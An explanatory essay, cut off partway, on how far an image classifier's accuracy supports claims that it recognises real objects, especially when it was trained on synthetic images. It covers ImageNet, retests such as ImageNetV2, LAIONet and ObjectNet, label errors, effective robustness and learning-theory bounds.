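# What an image classifier's accuracy shows about recognising real objects when it was trained on synthetic images

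## What an accuracy score measures and what a claim of recognition adds

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus", from a fixed list of classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes those numbers on a collection of labelled images, the training set. Developers then run the trained classifier on a second collection, the test set, which they kept out of training. The classifier's accuracy is the share of test images for which its label matches the one people assigned.

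A high accuracy does not by itself show that a classifier recognises objects in the world, though researchers and companies often take it to mean that. The conclusion needs further assumptions, and some of them change when the training images are synthetic, meaning that no camera took them. A synthetic image may come from a generative model, software that renders a 3D scene, a drawing program, or a procedure that adjusts pixels to serve some purpose. Developers who train on such images usually still want a classifier that works on photographs.

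### ImageNet and its photographs

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web, has been the standard test for image classification since the early 2010s. From 2012, the yearly competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) used 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images for classification, in 1,000 classes. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes. "ImageNet accuracy" therefore normally means accuracy on those 50,000 photographs, 50 for each class. The classes include 120 dog breeds but no general "dog" class, so anyone measuring a classifier's accuracy on dogs has to pool the breeds.

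The organisers took class names from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings, and entered them into image search engines in English and several other languages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, then saw each picture beside a definition of the class and voted on whether it showed the object. A picture entered the set only if a convincing majority agreed that it did. When the organisers later checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

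Researchers score the answers in two ways. Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct when the classifier's first choice matches the label. Top-5 accuracy, which the competition used, counts it as correct when the label is among the first five choices.

### Synthetic images and the four pairings

A generator is any model or program that makes synthetic images. *How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018) studies generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained in alternation, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones, and the first improves by producing images that the second misclassifies as real. Most recent work uses text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written description. These models learned from very large collections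 of captioned web images.

To render an image, a designer builds a 3D scene, and software computes how light would travel through it to a virtual camera. *BlendFusion* (2026) contrasts diffusion images, which often contain distorted geometry or objects that do not belong, with rendered images, which keep shape and lighting physically consistent. Its rendered dataset contains 7,500 image–caption pairs.

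*CoDA* (2025) describes the aim of dataset distillation as a compact synthetic dataset on which a model can train with far less computation and still perform competitively. How the images look hardly matters for this purpose. Some methods adjust pixel values directly, and the results can look like coloured noise. Others steer a generative model towards images that are useful for training. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) contrasts this approach with ordinary text-to-image models, whose makers optimise for visual realism, and concludes that progress in realism does not automatically yield better training data.

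Synthetic images usually depend on photographs at some stage. One distillation method that *CoDA* criticises first trains a diffusion model on all the photographs in ImageNet, which takes roughly 3,000 days of computing on one of Google's specialised chips. Some images are hard to class as either synthetic or photographic, such as photographs that a program has repainted in the style of another picture.

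Training images and test images can each be real or synthetic, which gives four pairings.

| Training images | Test images | Name in the literature | What the accuracy estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Ordinary test accuracy | How often a classifier trained on photographs labels similar photographs correctly |
| Synthetic | Real | GAN-train, or "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real" | How often a classifier trained on synthetic images labels photographs correctly |
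| Real | Synthetic | GAN-test | How often a classifier trained on photographs assigns synthetic images to their intended class |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | – | How often a classifier succeeds within the generator's own output |

A classifier's real accuracy is the share of test photographs it labels correctly, and its synthetic accuracy is the share of synthetic test images it labels correctly. The synthetic-to-real gap is the real accuracy of a model trained on photographs minus the real accuracy of the same kind of model trained on synthetic images. This gap is usually positive.

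The mixed pairings began as ways to grade generators. According to *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019), researchers came up with the idea independently at least four times for GANs alone, once with medical data. Shmelkov and colleagues explain why both mixed pairings are necessary. A classifier trained on generated images will do well on photographs (the GAN-train test) only if the generated images are realistic and cover enough of the variety in real images. The reverse test, GAN-test, does not measure variety, so a generator that reproduced a single training photograph perfectly, over and over, would score very well. Low GAN-train accuracy may come from missing variety, poor realism or confusion between classes, and the score alone does not distinguish these causes.

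### Three claims in "it recognises dogs"

A person who says that a classifier recognises dogs may be making any of three claims. The narrowest is that it correctly labels photographs like the test photographs. A wider claim is that it does so in all the conditions in which people or machines encounter dogs, including at night, from above, through a car window, or with the dog half hidden behind a sofa. The third is that it gives the right label because of features of dogs, such as muzzle, ears and coat, and not because of things around them, such as a lawn or a lead.

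None of these guarantees the next. A classifier could respond to muzzles and ears and still fail in the dark. It could also succeed in a wide range of places by responding to something that is not part of the dog but accompanies dogs nearly everywhere, such as a collar.

All three concern images of objects rather than the objects themselves. Russakovsky and colleagues state the competition's goal modestly, as estimating the content of photographs for retrieval and automatic annotation. Somebody chose to take each photograph, framed the subject and put it online, and in ImageNet's case several strangers then agreed on what it showed. A delivery robot's camera has no photographer to frame the object. Russakovsky and colleagues also report that the object fills 35.8% of the picture in the average ImageNet class, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an earlier benchmark.

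In 2011, the competition's organisers added a task in which the algorithm must also mark where the object is. They wanted to evaluate whether algorithms learn the appearance of the object itself rather than its surroundings, which the classification task could not show.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy experiment to show why accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data, however high, cannot reveal which rule a network follows. They trained a small network to distinguish drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new drawings with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had relied on position. At least three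 rules fit both the training data and a test set from the same source equally well: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to the object and can fail elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues describe some networks that label cows correctly on grass but miss them on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used the pneumonia rate there to make its predictions.

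It is not always clear whether a classifier recognises an object or relies on something incidental to it. Unlike a metal token, which has nothing to do with lungs, fur texture does belong to a dog, but a classifier that responds only to fur ignores most of what makes a dog. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on who is judging. Anyone who claims that a classifier works "because of features of dogs" therefore has to say which features count.

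### From a score to a claim

Educational testers have long asked what conclusions a score supports. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025; final version August 2026) applies their method to machine learning. It uses the formula M(F) ∧ A → I, which means that the measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I. The researcher states the inference, lists the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. The assumptions and their evidence make up the validity argument. Following the testing theorist Michael Kane, the paper compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the conclusion can fail if one step fails, even if the others hold.

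Three of their inferences matter for ImageNet. The first is generalisation, from the score on the test images to the score on the whole population of such images. Statisticians describe that population as a distribution, which assigns a probability to every labelled image that might turn up. For a classifier f, the error on n test images is

R̂(f) = (1/n) × (number of test images that f labels wrongly),

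and the quantity of interest is the expected error R(f), the probability that f mislabels a fresh image from the same distribution. Accuracy is one minus the error. The step from R̂ to R is sound if the test images are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them.

The last of these conditions is easy to check. If a classifier labels 90% of 50,000 images correctly, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50,000), or about 0.00134. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.26 percentage points. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, report a similar width for a real model, with 82.9% accuracy on the validation set and an interval from 82.5% to 83.2%. The interval is wider when accuracy is measured on fewer images. At 90% accuracy, it is about ±0.8 points for the 6,000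 validation images of the 120 dog breeds, and roughly ±8 points for the 50 images of a single breed.

These intervals cover only chance variation in which images were sampled for the test set. Photographs from another website, decade or continent form a different population, and a larger test set from the old population does not reduce the uncertainty about accuracy on the new one. Even within ImageNet, five wrong labels in 1,500 is a label error rate of 0.3%, which is larger than the ±0.26-point margin.

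The other generalisation conditions are harder to secure. Researchers have tuned models against the same 50,000 photographs for years, so the models are not independent of them. Recht and colleagues provide a way to keep the problems apart. They write L for error, S for the old test set, S′ for a new one, and D and D′ for the distributions behind them:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

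"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" divides the change in accuracy between an old and a new test set into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the effect of tuning to the old test set. The distribution gap is the effect of a difference between the populations the two sets were drawn from. The third part is sampling error, which for 10,000 new images is at most about one point either way. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the paper's new ImageNet photographs, far more than sampling error allows, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to the distribution gap.

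Extrapolation is the inference from one benchmark to others. It requires performance to hold up on related problems and populations, and scores on one metric to be informative about scores on another. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that absolute accuracy drops sharply under small changes in the images, but models mostly keep their ranking. In one comparison they cite, Kornblith, Shlens and Le applied 16 models trained on ImageNet to other classification datasets and found the ranking almost perfectly preserved. Accuracy on one dataset predicts accuracy on another so regularly that researchers use the term "effective robustness" for any accuracy a model achieves beyond the prediction.

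Conceptualisation, the inference from benchmarks to the task itself, depends more on argument than on measurement. The benchmark has to capture what image classification is, its pictures have to represent the classes, and its metric has to reflect success. ImageNet's range of classes is reasonably broad, but its labels are less adequate. Each picture has one label, although Shankar and colleagues (cited by Freiesleben and Zezulka) estimate that about a fifth of the pictures have several plausible ones. The top-5 metric allows for this by accepting any five answers that include the label, however implausible the other four are. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" get full marks, while "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" count as an error, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in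 a street.

They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better than others, but gives much weaker support to claims about absolute error rates on image classification in general. A ranking is enough to track progress in a field, but it is weak evidence that a given classifier recognises dogs, because the better of two models may still perform poorly in the conditions that matter, and both may depend on the grass in the background.

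These three inferences also don't cover the claim about causes. In a passage on language models, Freiesleben and Zezulka add that attributing a hidden capability to a model requires a theory of that capability and test data that sample the observable signs the theory ties to it. The same requirements seem fair for the claim "because of features of dogs". Testing it requires images that show the features of dogs without the things that usually accompany dogs, or those things without the features, and a random sample of web photographs contains few such images.

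### Construct validity and competence

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) are more critical in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They question construct validity, which they define as how well a benchmark's data and metrics represent the task it stands for. They compare ImageNet to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms have names such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. They argue that ImageNet's classes are a similar jumble, ranging from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". (The competition dropped that class in 2011, but the remaining classes still varied in how specific they were.) Objects tend to be in the centre of the picture. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China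 and India.

More pictures would answer some of these complaints, but Raji and colleagues think no finite dataset can stand for general visual ability, and that benchmarks should test well-defined tasks in a stated context. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a matter of degree, so they allow broad claims in principle but require more evidence for them. The disagreement matters less for narrow claims. On either view, a claim about where a classifier will work, on which classes and with what tolerance for error is testable. The claim should include the tolerance because the same accuracy can be enough for one use and too low for another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, while a person about to eat a mushroom would want 99% or more.

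A classifier can also score poorly on a test of an ability it has. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between performance, which is what a system does when tested, and competence, which is the set of internal rules and states that ultimately explains a capacity. For example, infants drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, yet they stare longer at objects that float without support, which suggests that they expect things to fall and lack only motor control.

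One constraint on a classifier is that it must choose from its list of labels. Some networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they have no option to answer "looks a bit like a crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restricted choice, the participants agreed with the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

Another of Firestone's examples concerns training data. Many networks label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin "elephant". They have a low shape bias, meaning that they seldom follow shape when shape and texture point to different classes. Geirhos and others then trained networks on pictures repainted so that texture no longer indicated the class, and these networks labelled images like the cat by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks had been capable of this all along but their training had never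 required it. That is true of the type of network, but a buyer gets a particular classifier, and it is not true of the one that answered "elephant", which had learned to classify by texture.

A low score on photographs after training on synthetic images counts against that classifier on those photographs, but only weakly against the idea that synthetic images can teach recognition. Similarly, one design's failure at a task is weak evidence about which mechanism the task requires. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in a case study of visual reasoning tasks that feedback connections might not be necessary, contrary to earlier suggestions.

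### What changes when the training images are synthetic

Developers usually collect one set of photographs and split it at random, so the training and test images come from the same population. A classifier trained on synthetic images learns from the generator's distribution but then has to work on photographs, which come from a different one. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it is tested or used on is called a distribution shift.

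Researchers can check for a shift by training a second classifier to tell real and synthetic images apart. If it beats chance on images it has not seen before, the two populations differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) applied this check to GAN images, and tests on raw pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly, though GANs of that period were crude by present standards. Even with better generators, the check is limited because a faint pixel pattern can reveal that an image is synthetic without affecting whether the image helps a classifier learn to recognise dogs.

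A test on photographs is still valid despite the shift. Freiesleben and Zezulka's generalisation conditions concern the test data, and they say in a note that a model need not have been trained for the problem on which it is evaluated. If a classifier learned only from renderings and then labels 90% of 50,000 independently drawn photographs correctly, its real accuracy on that population is 90%, give or take the same 0.26 points. But the developer can no longer forecast that figure from accuracy on held-out synthetic images, which estimates success within the generator's output and may be far from real accuracy.

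The independence condition also applies to the generator's training set. If that set included the test photographs, information about them can reach the classifier through the generated images. Shmelkov and colleagues kept the validation images out of their GANs' training data to make the test fair, and they observe that a number of GAN papers had not done so. This separation is much harder to guarantee for a text-to-image model trained on a very large set of images scraped from the web.

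A test on photographs exposes some shortcuts and misses others. If a generator leaves a particular texture on every dog it produces, a classifier may come to depend on that texture. It will then fail on real dogs, which will lower its accuracy on photographs. But a generator trained on web photographs can also reproduce their patterns, such as cows nearly always standing on grass. A classifier that learned from generated images to identify cows by the grass will do well on a test set of photographed cows, because most of those cows stand on grass too. A classifier that learned the same shortcut from photographs would do well for the same reason.

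## How classifiers trained on photographs do on new photographs

Classifiers trained on photographs also lose accuracy under even a small distribution shift, so part of any loss after training on synthetic images might also have occurred after training on photographs. Retests on new photographs show roughly how large that part may be.

### ImageNet rebuilt from the same source

Recht and colleagues made their new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps used to build the original validation set. They took pictures uploaded to Flickr in about the same years. Mechanical Turk workers saw these pictures in grids of 48 and selected the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its "selection frequency". For each class, the researchers drew ten pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original validation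 pictures, and then removed wrong labels by hand.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (older method, not a neural network) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet-large (best on the original set) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which is equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models mostly kept their order, and a straight line summarises the results well (in percentages):

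new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

The slope is evidence against a large adaptivity gap from tuning on the old pictures. Later models had been tuned more, so a large gap should have made their gains smaller on new pictures, but the gains were slightly larger. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have raised every model's score by the same amount, which would not change the slope.

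They also drew two other test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set when they used the ten pictures per class that workers selected most often, and 3.2 points lower when they used pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. On the matched version, it was 11.8 points lower. The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets, but average accuracy still varied by about 14 points among them, as much as it did between the best and worst post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested.

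The matching may have been flawed, since ten or so votes give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable a picture is. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reports that later work traced the drop to a statistical bias that the replication introduced by accident. That would explain why ImageNetV2 is harder, but it would not make classifiers any less sensitive to the choice of pictures. People seem to be less sensitive, since *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that humans label the original and ImageNetV2 pictures about equally well.

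### Pictures chosen by caption, and pictures taken to order

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet without human judges. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, for captions that contained the name of an ImageNet class and closely matched its definition. They chose images by caption alone, apart from a safety filter and a check for pictures with the class name written in them. The new dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 classes. Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by a further 5 to 10 points when the researchers weighted each class by how often it occurs in LAIONet.

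Captions can be misleading, so the drop might only reflect bad labels. To check this, Shirali and Hardt used CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned web images to match pictures with text. CLIP's accuracy on the two datasets differed by only 2 points. This is some evidence against bad labels as the explanation, but it is not decisive, because LAION's makers had used CLIP to discard pictures that did not fit their captions. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet.

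The LAIONet paper attributes classifiers' lower accuracy on LAIONet to the greater variety of its pictures. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures resemble each other less than ImageNet's do, and classifiers do poorly in the classes where the difference is large. ImageNet's workers saw each picture and could reject odd-looking examples of a class, while LAIONet's pictures were chosen by caption, which carries too little information for that. ImageNet's pictures are therefore more stereotyped than web pictures of the same things. The versions of ImageNetV2 with lower selection frequencies look more like LAIONet, which fits this explanation.

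ObjectNet (Barbu and colleagues, 2019) departs further from ordinary web photographs. People photographed household objects for it in assigned poses, places and viewpoints, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) reports that the accuracy of standard ImageNet classifiers drops by 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet. According to Taori and colleagues, Borji criticised ObjectNet's labels but still found a substantial drop after allowing for the problems.

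A classifier that reliably labels photographs like those in ImageNet can fail on the same kinds of object in unfamiliar positions. ObjectNet is a more relevant test than ImageNet for claims about recognising objects in all the conditions where people see them, and the classifiers of that period did badly on it.

### Wrong labels and pictures with several objects

Some of the errors counted against classifiers on ImageNet are errors in the labels. Later estimates of the share of wrong labels are far higher than the organisers' 0.3%. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites error rates of 6% for the validation set and 12% for 269 classes, mostly of wild animals, that researchers examined with ecologists. In some of those classes, more than 90% of the labels were wrong.

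Much of the trouble arose because ImageNet's workers judged one proposed label at a time, without knowing the other classes. Beyer and colleagues cite a picture labelled "quill", which seems acceptable until "feather boa" appears as an alternative. Some pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", have no real difference.

Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the validation set. They had a group of models propose labels for each picture, and kept the old label wherever all the models agreed with it. Five people judged each proposed label for the remaining 24,889 pictures, seeing up to eight labels at a time. Under the new labels, called ReaL, an answer is correct if it matches any label the annotators accepted. For each point of accuracy gained on the old labels, the less accurate half of the models tested gained about 0.86 points on ReaL, and the more accurate half gained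 0.51.

To find out why, they compared the models with an imaginary classifier that recognises every object in a picture and names one at random. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", which usually also contain a monitor and a keyboard, this classifier would match the old label 29.9% of the time, while two leading models matched it 71.1% of the time. The models had evidently learned which of several correct answers ImageNet tends to use as the label.

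Classifiers can favour ImageNet's label even when people see a different object as the main one. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues asked annotators to label every object in 10,000 validation pictures and pick the main one. They found 2,156 pictures with objects from more than one class, and in 650 of these most annotators chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label. Models still gave ImageNet's label much more often than a random choice among the objects would. For example, they answered "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) where people saw mainly a military uniform. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models had learned that uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while pickelhaubes appear less often in pictures labelled "military uniform".

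This is some of the best evidence from ordinary photographs that accuracy can come from patterns particular to the dataset as well as from the objects in it. Accuracy also understates what models can do. It was more than 10 points lower on pictures with several objects, but the gap nearly disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues counted the label of any object in the picture as correct.

### The accuracy line and effective robustness

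Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. When they plotted each model's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test set, the models trained only on ImageNet lay close to a line. The fit (r², where 1 is perfect) was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. A model with higher accuracy on shifted data may therefore just be a better model in general. To separate the two, they define the effective robustness ρ of a model f as

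ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from the ordinary accuracy.

Taori and colleagues illustrate effective robustness with two invented models. Model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and model B scores 90% and 76%. If the ImageNetV2 line is applied to A, it predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the shifted test, so A's effective robustness is 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points. The line predicts 79.7% for B, so B's effective robustness is −3.7 points. B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures, so a buyer who cares only about those pictures should choose B, even though its accuracy carries over less well.

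*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 trained models, and to satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. Training for longer, or on more pictures from the same source, moved models along the line but not off it. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture according to the training pictures most similar to it, fell on the same line as neural networks.

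Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale, which applies the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to each accuracy, accuracy rises linearly with s. The same holds for a second test set with a different μ and σ, so plotting the transformed accuracies on the two sets against each other also gives a straight line. The researchers stress that this is an illustration, not an established explanation, but it shows that a perfect line is compatible with classifiers that differ only in s, whatever features they use.

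The rankings can stay the same under larger changes than a new test set. Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, which has 1,000 classes that ImageNet lacks and 1,000 web images for each, chosen by caption without human checks. They trained nine types of network on it from scratch. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine ranked in the same order on both. Improvements over AlexNet, the earliest of the nine, were also nearly proportional on the two datasets.

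This result supports Freiesleben and Zezulka's conclusion that ImageNet is better at ranking models than at giving absolute error rates. However, it applies only to network designs, because each network was trained on ImageNot's classes before being tested on them. Salaudeen and Hardt did not test whether a classifier trained on one dataset works on the other. Better designs also do not always help in practice. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) fitted lines relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on several practical tasks. The slopes were below 0.05 for all but two tasks, so ten extra points on ImageNet went with less than half a point on the task. The exceptions were wildlife camera pictures (0.11) and microscope images of proteins in human cells (0.29).

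### Where the line breaks

In medical images, a classifier's accuracy on familiar data can fail to predict its accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Stronger variation in the training images reduced the spread in scores but did not remove it.

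Adding random noise to small photographs also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

The relation can even reverse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found real datasets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on shifted data. On such datasets, a developer who picks the model with the best ordinary score will miss the most robust one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong training labels together with features irrelevant to the class can be enough to cause this reversal. Shortcuts can also bend the relation into the moon-shaped curve that *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes.

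Choosing test pictures by how one model does on them also distorts the plot. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one network, ResNet-50, had labelled wrongly. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on these pictures, but among stronger models each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. A very low score on such a set can therefore be a poor guide to how later models will do.

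These exceptions matter for synthetic training because a generator can introduce its own shortcuts and mislabelled images. A line fitted to classifiers trained on photographs is a useful comparison for a classifier trained on synthetic images, but it may not predict that classifier's accuracy.

### Where leading models stand

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation pictures from 625 classes, mostly leaving out animals that only experts can tell apart. About 38% of the pictures received more than one label. For roughly a tenth, the new labels did not include the old one, and for another 4.3% no ImageNet class fitted.

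| Model | Main source of training | Old labels (%) | New labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels in the final stage | 90.1 | 90.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet labels and other pictures | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| SigLIP 2 (larger version) | Web images with text | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | Text and images, for general use | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | Text and images, for general use | 68.7 | 76.7 |

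GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL are multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text and answer in words. Correcting the labels cut the gap in accuracy between GPT-4o and EVA-02 from 13.7 points to 7.7. Kisel and colleagues count every answer as correct when no class fits the picture, which raises every model's accuracy. But the gap is still only 8.0 points on pictures with exactly one new label, where this rule does not apply.

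The order changes on pictures whose single new label contradicts the old one, with GPT-4o right on 38.3% of them and EVA-02 on 26.8%. This fits the earlier finding that models trained on ImageNet's labels pick up its labelling habits. EVA-02's remaining errors are about as common as contradictions between the old and new labels, so the old labels can no longer reliably distinguish the best models.

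A multimodal model's accuracy depends heavily on the answer options it is given, so the figure means little if the options aren't reported. On a sample of 625 pictures, GPT-4o chose the old label 99.6% of the time when the three alternatives were random classes. This fell to 90.7% when the alternatives were classes that another classifier often confuses with the label, and to 74.7% when the options were the full list of 1,000 classes. Kisel and colleagues used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, because of technical problems with GPT-5, so these figures don't show the limits of multimodal models in late 2026.

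Other recent papers report much the same for the best models. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% on ImageNet, a record for linear probing, in which developers freeze a trained network and fit only a simple final layer to the labels. *IronViT* (2026) compares models zero-shot, meaning without further training on the task's labelled examples, on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, a set of sketches, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures. PE-Core and SigLIP 2, which both learned directly from images paired with text, have the highest averages. Neither this comparison nor that of Kisel and colleagues includes ObjectNet, so high scores in them are weak evidence that a model can recognise objects in deliberately unusual poses and places.

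### New conditions or familiar ones

A high score on sketches shows recognition under new conditions only if the model had not already learned from sketches. A "zero-shot" model may still have done so, since the captioned web images used to train it include drawings, toys and paintings of most common things.

Several results suggest that the training data explain much of the robustness. Of the measures Taori and colleagues tested, only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts. Quantity alone was not enough, as one network trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2. Cutting ImageNet's training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. Shirali and Hardt cite work by Fang and colleagues, who found that neither the number of pictures, nor the use of language,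 nor the training objective accounted for CLIP's robustness, and that the likely main cause was the variety of its training data.

The size of the benefit also depends on the test. Among accurate models trained on extra data, the highest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues report is 2.1 points on ImageNetV2 and 29.1 on ImageNet-R. The difference may arise because ImageNet-R includes drawings and paintings. ImageNet's workers were told to exclude these, so a model trained only on ImageNet has seen few of them, while one trained on a broad web collection has probably seen many. However, a model trained to resist small pixel changes designed to fool it gained 22.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R without extra data.

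Miller and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect prior exposure to have an effect. They prove that, in a simplified two-class setting, simple classifiers fall near a line if the direction of the shift is independent of the training data. Extra training data that contain information about the shift break this condition and can lift a model above the line. A text-to-image generator can pass this information on to a classifier trained on its output.

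Whether a model has seen sketches before hardly matters to someone who needs to label sketches. It does matter for predicting accuracy in conditions missing from both the training data and the tests, because earlier scores are a much weaker guide there if they depended on exposure. Retraining the same model without the sketches would test that dependence more directly than adding another public test set.

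Testing a classifier on new photographs can show how stable its accuracy is across the populations researchers have tried, but not which features it uses, because new photographs of cows will mostly show grass too. ObjectNet breaks the usual link between object and background, but it also changes pose and viewpoint, so a 40-point drop in accuracy could come from dependence on the background, unfamiliar angles, or both.

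## What learning theory proves about training on synthetic images

A retest needs photographs that people have labelled. Developers who train on synthetic images would often rather judge the classifier by its accuracy on held-out synthetic images. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when a model's performance carries over to new data, states the assumptions under which this is safe. These assumptions are strong, and nobody can verify some of them for real generators. In experiments, though, classifiers usually perform much better than the theory can guarantee.

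### Real error and synthetic error

Let P be the distribution of real images and Q the distribution of images from a generator. Most of the theory deals with two labels, 0 and 1, which might stand for "bear" and "big cat". A classifier h has a real error err_P(h) and a synthetic error err_Q(h), each equal to one minus its accuracy on that distribution. The developer can easily measure err_Q(h) precisely by generating as many test images as needed, but err_P(h) is unknown.

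Theorists often assume a shared labelling rule, meaning that the probability that an image has label 1 depends only on the image, not on whether it came from a camera or a generator. P and Q then differ only in which images they contain and how often, which is known as "covariate shift". Some images are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier makes errors. Its error rate is the Bayes error, and any other classifier's excess error is its own error rate minus the Bayes error.

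### A general bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard bound on real error. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + ½ d(Q, P) + λ.

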